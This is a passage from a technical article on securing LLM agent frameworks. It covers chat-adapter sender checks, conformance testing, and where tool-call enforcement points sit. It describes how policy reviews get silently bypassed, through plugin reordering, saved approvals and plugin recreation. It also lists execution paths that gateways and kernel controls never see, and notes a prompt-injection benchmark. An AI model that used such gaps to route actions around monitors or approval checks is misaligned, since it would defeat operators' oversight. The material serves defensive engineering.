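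The 0 percent result is weaker evidence than 2,560 attacks might suggest. Zheng and Yang chose both the faults and the checks meant to stop them, and the 20 variations changed details such as names and amounts within a fixed pattern. They present the result as a test of whether the program follows its specification and warn against reading it as a real-world attack rate. They also built the six simpler arrangements themselves, so the percentages don't describe existing products.

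The 65.6 percent is more informative because that arrangement had a working policy check and a working final permit, but nothing verified what the adapter did between them. Zheng and Yang also removed parts of the full system one at a time. Without contract checks, 24 of the 128 combinations of fault and task became harmful again. The number was the same when an action could reach the outside world by a route that CONTINUITY didn't control.

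Developers using CONTINUITY must find all such routes themselves. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) addresses this part of the problem for agents that operate a computer. Its method lists every button handler, command, API route, script and MCP tool, and checks that each declared route passes through authorization. Its tests include leaving items off the list, since the check would miss an unlisted route.

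CONTINUITY also depends on correct labels, as `AuthorisedEvent` does. Zheng and Yang acknowledge that if a trusted component reaches a wrong conclusion, the system can preserve and enforce that conclusion. If a trusted chat adapter reported a display name as a stable ID, the wrong person could control the agent even if every later contract held.

### When ordinary operations change the order

Components can also fail in combination even when each one meets its own contract. In *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied five released agent frameworks, which they call harnesses. In one of these, DeepSeek Harness, they combined a plugin that sends each file edit to a policy service with another that asks the operator for approval. The framework runs such plugins in the order they registered and stops at the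 first one that gives an answer.

In one test, the policy plugin was set to run first, and an edit reached it. Switching that plugin from observing to enforcing, a documented operation, registered it again behind the approval plugin. When the operator then approved an edit that the policy prohibited, the approval ended the sequence, so the edit ran without a policy decision. Turning the approval plugin off and on again restored the check. The enabled plugins and final settings were the same whether or not the check ran, so an operator couldn't have seen the difference in the configuration.

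The configuration file didn't control the plugin order either. In all 24 starts with a recorded order, the approval plugin came first, although the file listed the policy plugin first.

A contract for the edit tool could prevent this. If the tool accepted only edits that carried the policy service's decision, much as the agent accepts only an `AuthorisedEvent`, a change in order would block the edit.

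### Costs

A common event type contains only the fields its designers included, so Slack threads, Discord roles and Matrix server names need extra fields or special rules. Without them, the adapter loses features that people chose the platform for. OpenClaw keeps many of these features by allowing plugin-defined identifiers, separate rules for rooms and threads, and five authorization modes. Each option also gives developers another way to make a mistake, especially the mode that skips the shared check.

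Shared labels can also understate what a platform proves. When Slack delivers events directly to OpenClaw, the connection ties each user ID to its sender. OpenClaw can also receive Slack events through a relay, which provides weaker proof. The two routes share one declaration, so Slack user IDs are graded only "asserted". A policy that required "verified" would reject them even on a direct connection, unless the plugin's developers gave each route its own declaration.

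Migration can temporarily weaken the contract. OpenClaw's older plugins mark an unreliable identifier with `dangerous: true`, and the new code treats it as "mutable". If the developer left the mark out, the new code treats the identifier as "asserted", which meets the default requirement. Display names would therefore pass in an old plugin whose developer never realised they can change. Treating unmarked identifiers as "mutable" would be safer, but it would lock people out of every older plugin that uses stable IDs and never needed the mark.

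Third-party adapters are the hardest to change because the framework's maintainers can't edit them. OpenClaw's migration guide describes replacing broad collections of shared code with smaller, documented parts, partly because developers couldn't tell which functions were meant to stay stable. Some older extensions no longer load. An operator who depends on an abandoned adapter may stay on an old version of OpenClaw and miss its security fixes, including those for other channels.

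Even a strict contract may not stop an adapter developer who is trying to get around it. OpenClaw's Slack advisory describes installed plugins as trusted, and a plugin that runs in the same process as the core may be able to change the objects that `authorise` depends on. An operator who doesn't trust an adapter's developer needs to isolate the adapter from the agent's process or not use the adapter.

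## Conformance tests for safety behaviour

A contract may require every adapter to refuse unlisted senders, but operators can't rely on this until someone has tested it on each adapter. A conformance suite runs one set of cases against all the adapters and checks for the same results. Each adapter needs a driver, a small piece of test code that turns a general case, such as "a stranger writes in a group", into events and settings for the adapter's platform.

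Warden's *contract* (2026) illustrates the basic arrangement. It is a test package for Go software that supports several storage backends. The package contains the tests, and a backend's developer supplies only a function that creates a fresh store. According to the documentation, the tests define "what a Warden store has to do", whichever backend it uses. The package is public, so outside developers can run the same tests on their own backends.

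Chat adapters need more elaborate drivers. According to the group-chat guide for openskynet, a fork of OpenClaw, Telegram and WhatsApp take a list of permitted group senders. The guide's example configuration lists permitted Discord channels under each server and permitted Slack channels by name. A driver must translate "allow this person in this room" into each of these forms. If the translation is wrong, a test can pass because the adapter rejected a badly formed event, not because it checked the sender.

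### Shape and behaviour

A shape test checks that an adapter has a particular part, such as a sender check. A behaviour test sends an event from an unlisted sender and checks that nothing reaches the agent. PraisonAI's Slack adapter would have passed the shape test, because it had a working sender check that the mention handler never called.

In the OpenClaw commit *Tests*, the tests for directories, which list a platform's people and groups, check adapters at two levels. For most adapters, they call the lookup functions and inspect the results, but for WhatsApp and personal Zalo accounts they only confirm that a directory exists. The code labels the two levels "lookups" and "presence", so a reviewer can at least see which adapters have the weaker test.

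Some behaviour tests cover only the shared rule. rsclaw, another agent gateway, tests its direct-message policies entirely in memory, with no chat channels. Those tests can show that the rule is correct, but not that a Slack mention reaches it. OpenClaw's testing guide says of a different component, the code that runs the agent, that "helper-only tests are not a sufficient substitute" for tests of the full path.

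### A test matrix

For an allowlist, the whole suite can be a short loop:

```
for each adapter a:
    for each entry point e that a handles:
        for each case s:
            start a fresh agent with the settings for s
            driver[a].send(e, s)
            compare what reached the agent with expected[s]
```

Each test case has the same expected result for every adapter and entry point. Checks of what reached the agent have to include text added to a session's history or queue, because some of OpenClaw's button faults added text without starting a new request.

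Suppose a framework has three adapters and the suite produces the results below. Each number is how many times the event reached the agent. The correct results in every row are 1, 0 and 0.

| Adapter | Entry point | Permitted sender | Forbidden sender | Chat type missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | Message | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Slack | Mention | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Telegram | Message | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Telegram | Button | 0 | 0 | 0 |
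| Mattermost | Message | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The Slack mention handler doesn't check senders, and the Mattermost adapter fails open when an event lacks a chat type. Telegram's button handler drops every press, including those in the permitted-senders column, which is the positive control, perhaps because the driver sends a malformed button press. Its zeros for the other two cases are therefore not evidence that the allowlist works.

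The framework's developers have to decide the correct results before they run the suite. OpenClaw promises "the same group rules across group-capable channels", which specifies how to treat a forbidden sender in a group but not what an adapter should do when the chat type is missing. Other specifications do cover missing information. JCP's *Java Authorization Contract for Containers*, a standard for Java application servers, requires the component that decides on permissions to refuse any request that refers to a set of policies that isn't in service. A tester can turn that requirement directly into a test case.

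More cases come from past faults, such as a stranger who uses a permitted person's display name, someone approved only for direct messages who writes in a group, and a permitted person who writes in the wrong channel. Eight cases on 15 adapters with 6 entry points each make 720 tests, which run quickly because they don't need a language model. Most of the work is in writing the drivers, which must simulate 90 combinations of platform and event.

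This suite would have caught PraisonAI's fault, but only if it had included tests for mentions. The four cases in the vulnerability report are a small version of the suite, and three of them fail for mentions. A developer who forgets the check in the mention handler may also forget to write tests for mentions.

OpenClaw's *Tests* commit solves this problem well for a different feature. One test searches the source code of every bundled adapter for code that registers a session binding, which links a conversation to an agent session. The test fails if an adapter registers a binding but has no contract test. A similar search for event handlers would have flagged PraisonAI's mention handler before anyone had thought about what mentions should do.

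### OpenClaw's contract tests

As of September 2026, OpenClaw's *Contract tests* describes a suite that checks every registered channel and plugin. The channel tests cover registration, eight parts of the channel interface, session bindings, outgoing messages, threads, directories, default group policies and authorization for configuration changes. These category names don't show what each test requires, so the table draws on OpenClaw's test code where it is available.

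| Test | What it requires | What it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Group policy | Each channel enforces its default group policy | Known only from the documentation |
| Configuration changes | No change if the account it comes from or the account it affects forbids changes | Shared function, with two made-up channels |
| Pairing | Approval for direct messages doesn't admit a person to groups | Shared function, with sender matching for three channels |
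| Incoming messages, March version | An accepted message reaches the agent with the right fields | Message code of five adapters |

The configuration tests check safety behaviour, including that the shared function refuses a change whose target is ambiguous. They use made-up channels, so they can't show whether the Slack or Telegram adapter calls that function.

The pairing test runs once for "message" and once for "reaction" on BlueBubbles, Signal and Mattermost, but the code uses those words only in the test's name. Both runs make the same check, so someone reading the results could wrongly conclude that the suite covers reactions.

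Developers can find such gaps by putting an old fault back and checking that a test fails. This test, for instance, would still pass if they removed the sender check from Signal's reaction handler.

The *Tests* commit gathered the incoming-message tests for Discord, Signal, Slack, Telegram and WhatsApp into one file. Every case uses a message that the adapter should accept, and the Telegram case sets the group policy to "open". By September, OpenClaw no longer had a standalone file for these tests, but it had kept the helper functions, which an adapter's own tests can call. The missing file is therefore poor evidence of a gap in testing, and removing it lost no refusal tests because the March version had none.

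The same commit widened the suite but disabled one of its checks. Developers used to list by hand which of the eight interface parts each of 20 adapters provided, and a test compared the list with the adapter. The new code builds the list from the adapter itself, so the comparison can't fail. If an adapter lost its threading support by accident, the old test would have failed, but the new suite would skip its threading tests. Each new bundled adapter now joins the suite automatically, which probably matters more than the lost check. The optional `security` part isn't among the eight in either version.

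The contract tests run in continuous integration (the automated checks on proposed changes), but the default local command, `pnpm test`, skips them. A developer can therefore see every local test pass and only later learn of a contract failure. This weakens security only if the maintainers accept changes that fail the automated checks. In OpenClaw's contributor guide, the maintainers ask people to make sure those checks pass.

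### Faults that got past the suite

OpenClaw had the contract suite by 23 March 2026, after most of the February repairs. The *Tests* commit replaces earlier versions of some files, so parts of the suite are older, and it is hard to tell which faults the first tests could have caught.

At least one fault was introduced later, in OpenClaw 2026.4.10, and fixed in 2026.4.14 (OSV, *CVE-2026-43583*, 2026). After a restart, OpenClaw recovered queued media without the session context, so it could fail to apply a group's tool policy. A suite that only sends new events to a running agent would miss this. Saltzer and Schroeder included recovery in complete mediation, and a test matrix can cover it as another entry point.

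Another fault, still present in version 2026.3.24, arose when an operator permitted certain rooms, set the group policy to "allowlist" and left the list of senders empty. According to Mondoo's *GHSA-63mg-xp9j-jfcm*, the adapters for Google Chat and personal Zalo accounts then silently changed the policy to "open", which let everyone in those rooms instruct the agent. OpenClaw's documentation describes its group-policy tests as covering the fallback, which probably means what happens when the operator hasn't set a policy, whereas in this case the operator had set one.

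These cases show that the suite had gaps, but not that it was ineffective. Faults that the automated checks catch before release never become advisories, and nobody has published a count of such faults.

### Tests of the wrong rule

OpenClaw's developers may have written a test that required the Google Chat behaviour. The shared code had a test called "maps open/allowlist based on effective sender allowlist". Its name suggests that it expected the policy to become "open" when the list was empty, which the advisory calls a fault. If so, correcting the fault would have made the test fail, as with the old Telegram test for usernames.

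Two parts of OpenClaw also handled an empty list differently. In *fix(doctor): detect groupPolicy=allowlist with empty groupAllowFrom*, the running code treated an empty list of group senders as unset and fell back to the general allowlist. The `doctor` command, which checks an operator's configuration, did not use this fallback and gave a false warning. The developers changed `doctor` to match the running code.

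The two parts were then consistent, but an operator who writes an empty list may well mean that nobody should have access. Developers who build a conformance suite by recording what the software already does will preserve choices like this unreviewed. They should take the expected results from the documentation and, where the documentation is unclear, decide on the rule and write it down first.

### Comparing sibling code

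Differential testing avoids part of this problem. The tester gives equivalent input to two pieces of code that should behave alike and investigates any difference. Let N(a, e, s) be the number of times that case s reaches the agent through entry point e of adapter a. The test reports a possible fault if:

N(a, e, s) ≠ N(a′, e′, s).

A tester can find inconsistent safety checks by sending the same change along two routes and comparing the results, without knowing which result is correct. OSV's *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9* describes a case in OpenClaw where the `config.patch` operation refused a client that lacked administrator permission, but the same client could change the channel allowlists with the `/allowlist` chat command. This test would have exposed the difference. The record recommends giving `/allowlist` the same check that the `/config` and `/plugins` commands already had.

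Differential testing misses mistakes that all the adapters share. Comparing OpenClaw's Telegram and Nextcloud Talk adapters in January would have shown no difference on this point, because both accepted names. Testing each adapter against a few fixed expectations, such as "an unlisted sender never reaches the agent", covers these shared mistakes. Differential testing also reports legitimate differences between platforms, which someone has to review.

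Conformance tests are also useful after a repair. OSV's *CVE-2026-34506* (2026) records that the Microsoft Teams adapter let senders bypass the allowlist when an operator had permitted rooms but left the sender list empty. OpenClaw's developers fixed this in version 2026.3.8. OSV's *CVE-2026-33578* records a similar fault in the Google Chat and personal Zalo adapters. The developers fixed that one in version 2026.3.28, which was 20 days later, judging by the version numbers. The WhatsApp adapter had needed a related repair even earlier, according to OpenClaw's *fix(whatsapp): groupAllowFrom sender filter bypassed when groupPolicy is allowlist*.

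If the Teams developers had added their failing case to a shared suite, the Google Chat and Zalo adapters would probably have failed it the same day. The suite can test only adapters that have a driver. For the rest, a developer can search by hand, or with a tool such as AgentGG, for code that makes the same decision.

### Who has to pass

Kubernetes, which runs applications across groups of servers, has one of the best-known conformance suites. Vendors run the suite on their own versions of Kubernetes and submit the results to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which lets versions that pass carry the "Certified Kubernetes" label. Vendors can still sell versions that haven't passed, but without the label.

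The Kubernetes conformance suite does test some security behaviour. In one test, an administrator has configured Kubernetes to consult an outside policy service and to fail closed, but Kubernetes can't reach the service. To pass, it must refuse the operation. This is the same kind of test as the one for the missing chat type.

The Kubernetes conformance suite has long left out network policies, which restrict which programs can connect to one another. These policies depend on an optional network plugin. If the installed plugin doesn't support them, even a certified system will accept a policy without an error and not enforce it. The suite excludes optional features because every certified product must pass every test. An agent framework could instead test each control on every adapter that declares support for it.

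OpenClaw's suite mainly covers the adapters in its own repository. OpenClaw's *Plugin testing* says that the test helpers are for bundled plugins and that the published package doesn't include them. Outside developers would have to copy the helpers or write their own, whereas Warden's outside developers can import its tests. The page also warns that a plugin test with a hand-written imitation of OpenClaw's interface skips the real loader's checks. It recommends at least one test with the loader for each feature the plugin registers, but an outside developer can publish a plugin without following this advice.

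Code coverage, the share of a program that its tests run, is a poor substitute for conformance tests. PraisonAI's mention handler had no sender check, so one test with a permitted sender could have run every line without exposing the fault. OpenClaw described its test setup as having coverage thresholds in June and called the coverage figures informational by September, but the change hardly matters for this kind of fault.

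### Simulated and live platforms

OpenClaw's contract tests run against simulated platforms, without real API keys. This makes them fast and repeatable, but a driver can simulate only what its author knows about the platform. If the author believes that Mattermost always supplies a chat type, every simulated event will have one.

A framework's developers can reduce this risk by running a few test cases each night against real accounts. Even four cases per platform are useful: a message and a mention, each from a permitted and a forbidden account. After an upgrade, an operator can run the same check using a second account that isn't on the allowlist.

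OpenClaw operators can also use its Policy plugin, which compares their settings with written requirements and reports differences. According to OpenClaw, the plugin doesn't enforce those requirements on tool calls or change behaviour when a request arrives. The plugin can find an allowlist that someone has switched off, but operators still need to send a test message to find a handler that ignores the allowlist.

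### Operations that undo a control

A complete test matrix on live platforms can still miss a fault if each test starts with a fresh agent. In their study of agent frameworks, Xia and colleagues found a policy plugin that moved behind an approval plugin, and several other controls that worked until an ordinary operation disabled them.

A test in OpenCode, a coding agent, used a plugin that sends edits to a policy service for review. The operator answered "always" to one approval prompt, which saved a rule allowing later edits. The plugin reviewed only requests that still needed approval, so the next edit, which the policy prohibited, ran without review in all four runs. In two control runs, the operator answered "once" and the plugin continued to review every edit. Removing the saved rule restored the reviews.

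Another plugin, Airlock for DeepSeek Harness, tracks whether text came from an untrusted source and restricts what the agent may do with it. Changing only Airlock's log location made the framework recreate the plugin. The new copy had no record of the earlier source, so it allowed an edit it should have blocked.

Airlock also lost track of some sources when the framework shortened the conversation history, because a newer release had renamed the fields that Airlock read. Xia and colleagues updated Airlock to read the new names, which preserved the restriction when the history was shortened but not when the framework next recreated the plugin. A second repair, which rebuilt the record from the conversation history, preserved the restriction in both cases. It failed 41 of the plugin's 390 existing tests because their simulated framework lacked a function that the repair used, so a developer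 who relied on those tests alone could have rejected the better repair.

Ordinary checks did not reveal that policy reviews had stopped. In the DeepSeek Harness case, the policy and approval plugins both remained active, and the policy plugin still blocked a prohibited read. With the approval plugin installed, five language models made 28 reads and 28 edits, and the policy service evaluated all of the reads but none of the edits. In a separate programming task, the models' work passed all 390 tests whether or not the policy service had evaluated their changes.

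The researchers found the missing reviews by matching each edit with a record of a policy decision. A conformance suite should do the same, because even without a policy check, an action can be harmless by luck or be stopped by another component. The suite should also repeat its cases after upgrades, restarts, settings changes and saved approvals. Testing every order soon becomes impractical, since five operations in sequences of three give 5³ = 125 combinations for each case, so developers have to choose the sequences that operators use.

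Xia and colleagues chose their cases to show different ways frameworks combine controls and keep their state, not to be a representative sample. The DeepSeek Harness releases were also previews. The results are good evidence that routine operations can disable a control without warning, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Connectors that change after approval

An outside company can also change an adapter after the operator has tested it. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* found changes in 931 of 2,517 connectors, or 37 percent, between mid-May and the end of June 2026. These included new tools, rewritten descriptions, different input fields and changed permissions.

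Far fewer connectors gained permissions. PromptArmor counted 86 new permission scopes, each of which gives a connector access to certain data or actions. Slack, Brex and Dropbox seem to account for 57 of them. If PromptArmor counted each connector's requests separately, at most 32 connectors, or about 1 percent, gained new scopes. Twenty-one connectors that could previously only read data gained tools to create, edit or delete it.

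PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such changes, so it benefits if they sound alarming, and many of the rewritten descriptions may be harmless. But some changes were large. Slack's connector went from 14 tools to 32, including tools to delete and edit messages. An operator's tests of the original 14 would not cover the rest.

PromptArmor suggests using a connector's past changes to estimate the risk of future ones. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tested a similar idea on 89 days of records from the public registry of MCP servers. Rechecking the 5 percent of servers that had changed most would find only about 20 percent of later description changes among servers already in the registry, compared with the 5 percent expected from choosing at random. It would find only about 10 percent of all later description changes, because about half occurred on new servers,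 which had no history to rank.

The registry also lacks tool definitions, which matter most here. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, found none in any of the registry's 72,606 version records, because the registry's format has no place for them. Someone who watches only the registry can't see that a server has added a tool for deleting files.

A framework can get the tool list from the server, so it could save the list when the operator approves the connection, compare it with the current list each time the agent connects, and withhold new or altered tools until the operator has reviewed them. This would catch most of the changes that PromptArmor counted. It wouldn't catch a change in what a tool does if its name, description and inputs stay the same, so the operator would also have to run the tool on a test account and check the result.

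## Enforcement outside the adapters

An operator can avoid relying on every adapter by putting one enforcement point, where a control receives each action and can stop it, on a route that all the adapters' actions take. The control can't stop actions that take another route.

An agent might use two MCP servers that offer the same file-reading tool. The framework calls one remotely over HTTP and starts the other as a program on its own machine, communicating with it over standard input and output. A gateway in front of HTTP tool servers checks calls to the remote server but never receives calls to the local one.

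*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) measured this difference with the gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. The gateway recorded decisions for HTTP tool calls but none for the same kind of call over standard input and output. When the researchers also routed local tool servers through the gateway, it checked both. The two connections are sibling adapters, so a central control can also protect adapters unevenly.

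### What each enforcement point can inspect

| Enforcement point | What it receives | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Network gateway | Tool name, arguments, request headers | The user's original request, unless the framework sends it |
| Tool dispatcher | Tool name, arguments, session, often the whole conversation | Actions that don't begin as a tool call |
| External service | Whatever the calling tool submits | Everything else |
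| Operating-system kernel | File paths, network addresses, processes | Tool, session, purpose, encrypted content |

A network gateway is the easiest to install, because the operator only has to change the address the agent uses to reach its tools. It can check arguments as well as tool names. This matters for a command that sets how many copies of an application run, since setting it to three may be fine but setting it to zero shuts the application down. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a gateway that sends the agent, user, tool, arguments and session details to a separate policy engine for a decision.

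*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, gives the example of a user who asks for a sales summary for the company's leaders. The agent reads customer records and then tries to email an outside address. Both tools are permitted, and only the combination is suspicious. A gateway can record that the agent read the customer records, but it can't determine whether the user wanted an outside recipient unless the framework passes on the original request.

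The tool dispatcher is the part of a framework that sends each tool call to the right tool. A check there has the most context because it can read the conversation. But *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports that the default code in LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex leaves the developer to decide whether a call is authorized. A dispatcher check also loses most of its advantage if it receives only the call. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes the point where a tool call leaves the system as the most commonly checked and the one with the least information about what the agent intended.

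An external service is a separate program that approves or rejects each tool action before it runs. Companies that use a hosted agent such as ChatGPT don't control its code or the machines it runs on, so they can use such a service only if the vendor makes the agent call it before each action.

The kernel is the core of the operating system, and every file, process and network operation goes through it. But a control there receives only a request to connect to an address, with nothing to show that the agent is sending an email, and it can't read encrypted traffic. *AARM* therefore forbids vendors from claiming compliance based on kernel monitoring alone.

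*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies 1,361 rules in the coding-agent instruction files of 64 software projects. The kernel could enforce about 45 percent of them, because they concern a single operation or a sequence of operations. Most of the rest concern the contents of files or the agent's reasoning and style. Even for an enforceable rule such as "run the tests before committing", someone must first specify which command runs the tests. The paper's kernel control, also called ActPlane, lets the agent add that detail to a rule but not weaken any rule loaded before the agent started.

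### Fifteen paths and eight designs

Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect. These include tools that run inside the framework's own process, programs the framework starts, direct network connections, tool calls over HTTP or local connections, scheduled jobs, and work delegated to another agent. They worked these out from existing frameworks, in discussion with two AI models, so a framework with an unusual design could have a path that isn't on the list.

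They then defined eight designs, each combining a position for the control with the network rules around it. For each design, they worked out which paths are checked, meaning the action crosses an enforcement point. Something other than the policy, such as a network block, can also prevent an action, or the action can take effect unchecked.

The table gives the number of paths each design should check in any installation and the results of the researchers' 15 test actions. The two 15s are unrelated, because the test actions used only four of the paths.

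| Design | Paths it should check | Result for the 15 test actions |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | Checked none |
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | 1 | Checked HTTP tool calls only |
| Same gateway, direct network connections blocked | 1 | Same, and blocked 2 network actions |
| Same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | Checked all 7 tool calls, blocked 2 network actions |
| Framework's own permission system | 5 | Checked all 7 tool calls |
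| Permission system and HTTP gateway | 5 | Checked all 7 tool calls |
| Policy engine at the dispatcher | 5 | Checked all 7 tool calls |
| Kernel control | 13 | Checked 7 other actions, no tool calls |

Adding a gateway to the framework's permission system provides more information about some calls but doesn't cover any new paths. Five of the 15 paths cross no enforcement point in any design below the kernel, so combining gateways and dispatchers doesn't help with them. These five are operations that the framework's process performs directly, local intermediaries, scheduled jobs, background processes and requests that begin at a tool server.

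### How guardscope measures coverage

A control's own log can't show which actions it missed. guardscope therefore compares the log with records from a separate sensor in the kernel, which the researchers treat as ground truth. If the kernel recorded an action and the control logged no decision for it, the action was unchecked. If the control reports a refusal, guardscope checks that the action doesn't appear in the kernel records.

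The program replays the same actions through a real framework each time, mostly one called Pi, with no language model involved. Before each run, it submits an action that the policy must refuse, and it starts measuring only after the enforcement point has refused the action and the refusal is in the log. Without this step, a control that was still starting up would seem to have gaps it doesn't have. Operators could run the same check after every restart.

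ActPlane checked seven of the 15 actions in its run. It allowed six and denied one, which was an attempt to start a program. It did not check the other eight: all seven tool calls and one network action.

In the runs by Toyoda and colleagues, the kernel control ActPlane checked tool calls over neither HTTP nor standard input and output, though a control in the kernel should be able to check both. They describe the runs as confirming the expected coverage, which is generous for the kernel. They explain that 13 paths is an upper limit for the position, and that a real product covers only the operations its developers have attached checks to. An operator who chose ActPlane for its position in the kernel could therefore overestimate its coverage. ActPlane also loaded on only one of the three kernel versions the researchers mention trying for this test.

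The measurements still support combining a kernel control with one inside the framework. The framework's permission system checked only the seven tool calls, and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions. Together they would have covered 14 of the 15, and the design that blocks direct network connections stopped the remaining one. The combined total comes from adding the results of separate runs, since nobody tested the controls together.

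The largest limitation is that the test actions used only four paths: HTTP tool calls, calls over standard input and output, direct operations by the framework's process, and direct network connections. The results for the other 11 paths come from analysing the designs. OpenClaw was included only in the HTTP gateway test, where its results matched Pi's. A checked action may still be unsafe, because the policy may be wrong.

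Measuring coverage is worthwhile even for developers who know their system well. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a kernel-level control and withdraws an earlier claim that all 123 paths went through it. A tool built to list and test the paths found 59, of which 43 went through the control.

Most existing products use the designs with narrower coverage. In guardscope's classification, which relies mainly on documentation, LiteLLM appears both as a gateway for HTTP tools only and as one that also covers local servers if the operator enables them. An operator therefore can't tell from the product's name which paths it checks.

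Some newer systems are designed to combine wide coverage with more context. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts a tool's requests to the operating system and uses a language model to judge whether each unfamiliar request is safe and necessary for the task. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent in a small virtual machine and checks everything that leaves it. When the policy doesn't determine whether a file change is allowed, KAIROS keeps the change in a private copy and lets the agent continue, so the decision can take later behaviour into account.

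On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against instructions hidden in the material they read, KAIROS reduced the attack success rate from 47.0 to 2.7 percent without reducing the number of legitimate tasks completed. A stricter version that refused every doubtful action was about equally secure but completed only 42.7 percent of legitimate tasks. The checks add about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request.

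### SoundGate

guardscope measures which actions reach a control. SoundGate, the external service that Khan built to repair the approval and cancellation faults in agent frameworks, deals with what the control should do when an action arrives.

A request has three parts: the run it belongs to, a key that identifies the action, and whether the action needs approval. SoundGate applies these rules in order:

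```
submit(run, key, needs_approval):
    if run in cancelled:          refuse
    if (run, key) in released:    refuse as a duplicate
    if (run, key) in rejected:    refuse
    if needs_approval:            hold until someone decides
    else:                         record as released, and release
```

If an operator rejects a held action, SoundGate moves it to the rejected list, so the agent can't succeed by asking again. If the operator cancels the run, SoundGate drops the run's held actions and refuses any that arrive later. A tool running on a thread the framework can't stop may keep computing, but it won't get permission to act.

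The key must stay the same when a framework repeats a step. If a tool uses `refund:` followed by the order number, SoundGate recognises a repeated refund and refuses it. If the tool generates a new key for each attempt, SoundGate treats every repeat as a new action and the customer may get two refunds. Using one key for two different actions makes SoundGate refuse the later one, but this mistake is at least visible.

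SoundGate also relies on the developer to flag the actions that need approval. It holds individual actions rather than the whole run, so if only the refund were flagged in the earlier example, the email announcing it would go out at once, before anyone had approved the refund. Khan presents holding individual actions as an advantage because harmless lookups can continue during a pause, but somebody still has to recognise that the email isn't harmless.

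SoundGate worked in every framework Khan tested, provided the relevant actions were marked and submitted. In the SoundGate version of the live-model experiment on LangGraph, no action got through during an approval pause in any of the 1,200 runs.

### What Khan verified

Khan wrote a mathematical description of SoundGate's rules and proved that they hold for any number of runs and keys. A separate program checked every state of smaller versions of this description, the largest with about 75 million states, and found no violation.

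These results are about the description, and the running program could differ from it. Khan therefore sent the same random operations to both and compared their answers and stored records after each one. They agreed on all 12 million operations. If each operation had a probability p of revealing a difference, the chance of seeing none in n independent operations would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives:

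p ≈ 3/n = 3/12,000,000 = 2.5 × 10^−7.

With 95 percent confidence, fewer than one in four million operations like those in the test would reveal a difference. Unusual sequences could still behave differently. To reduce that risk, Khan also tried all 20 possible operations from each of the 729 states that a system with two runs and two keys can reach, and again found no difference.

Earlier versions of SoundGate had two faults. In one, SoundGate could release the same action twice if a tool resubmitted a held action without the approval flag. In the other, a late rejection could mark an action as rejected after SoundGate had already released it. Khan fixed both, then put five deliberate mistakes into the program to check the tests, which caught all five.

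SoundGate is also fast enough for most uses. In simulated customer-service conversations lasting more than half a minute, it added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each action that changed something. A program immediately approved each of the 20 such actions, and all of them went through. Saving every decision to disk before answering, so that SoundGate can recover from a crash, raises the median to between about 7 and 11 milliseconds. Both delays are much shorter than the time a person takes to press Approve.

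### The condition that every action is submitted

All of these guarantees depend on complete mediation. SoundGate can't hold an action that a tool never submits, and the proof assumes that every tool waits for permission. The code that connects a Python tool is only 22 lines long, but developers have to add it to every tool that can change something. Khan considers finding those tools in a large program the main burden of using SoundGate.

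Operators can reduce this risk by configuring Linux so that the tools' processes can reach only SoundGate over the network. If a developer forgets to connect a payment tool, the payment fails with an error the first time anyone tries it, so the mistake doesn't go unnoticed. Khan tested this arrangement with all five Python frameworks. The network rule doesn't cover changes to local files or communication between local programs, so Khan used additional Linux restrictions for those.

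If SoundGate becomes unavailable, the connecting code blocks the agent from making changes until SoundGate is running again. That is the right default for payments, but an operator who uses the agent to respond to emergencies needs another way to act.

### Why a central check can't correct the sender

Suppose a Telegram adapter identifies users by username and admits a stranger who has taken over the username @alice. The stranger asks the agent to email a customer list, and the model calls the email tool. Alice is allowed to make such requests, so the tool call looks normal.

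Let x be the record that reaches the enforcement point, and let G be the rule that decides whether to allow it. If Alice's request and the stranger's produce the same record, then:

G(x_Alice) = G(x_stranger).

No improvement to G can distinguish the two cases. SoundGate's record has no sender field, and adding one wouldn't help here because the adapter would fill it with "alice" both times.

An approval prompt gives the operator a chance to notice a stranger's request if the prompt goes to someone other than the stranger. SoundGate requires a secret code with each decision, which stops outsiders from forging approvals. But if the chat adapter accepts the stranger as an approver and passes on their button press, the approval will carry a valid code.

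Other central controls make similar assumptions. KAIROS treats the person who issues the task as trusted. *Right to History* (2026) describes a system that records every agent action in the same way, whether the command came from the local machine or a messaging app, but the system doesn't evaluate the sender.

A fault in OpenClaw shows how one adapter can make a correct central rule fail. OpenClaw reserves some tools, such as the task scheduler, for the agent's owner. According to OSV's *GHSA-2hm8-rqrm-xfjq*, the developers replaced the separate owner checks in individual tools with a check in shared code in version 2026.2.19. The shared code relied on a value called `senderIsOwner`.

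The Discord voice code didn't supply that value, and OpenClaw treated a missing value as true. GitLab's *GHSA-wpg9-4g4v-f9rc* (2026) describes how this let another person in the voice channel reach the owner's tools. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25497* lists version 2026.3.2 as the fix. The voice code now always passes the value, and the shared code assumes that an unknown sender of a chat request is not the owner. This default protects against an adapter that omits the value, but not against one that wrongly reports a stranger as the owner.

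OpenClaw's rules about which tools each sender may use were also enforced centrally, but they had the same problem with changeable names as the adapters. GitLab's *GHSA-wpph-cjgr-7c39* (2026) records that the developers added labels to show whether an entry is an ID, a phone number, a username or a display name, and made unlabelled entries match only IDs.

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* puts identity before limits on what the agent may do. It states that everyone who can message an agent with tools "shares that agent's delegated tool authority". If one adapter admits a stranger by mistake, that stranger therefore gets much the same power as the people the operator meant to admit.

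### Moving the check, combining layers or repairing adapters

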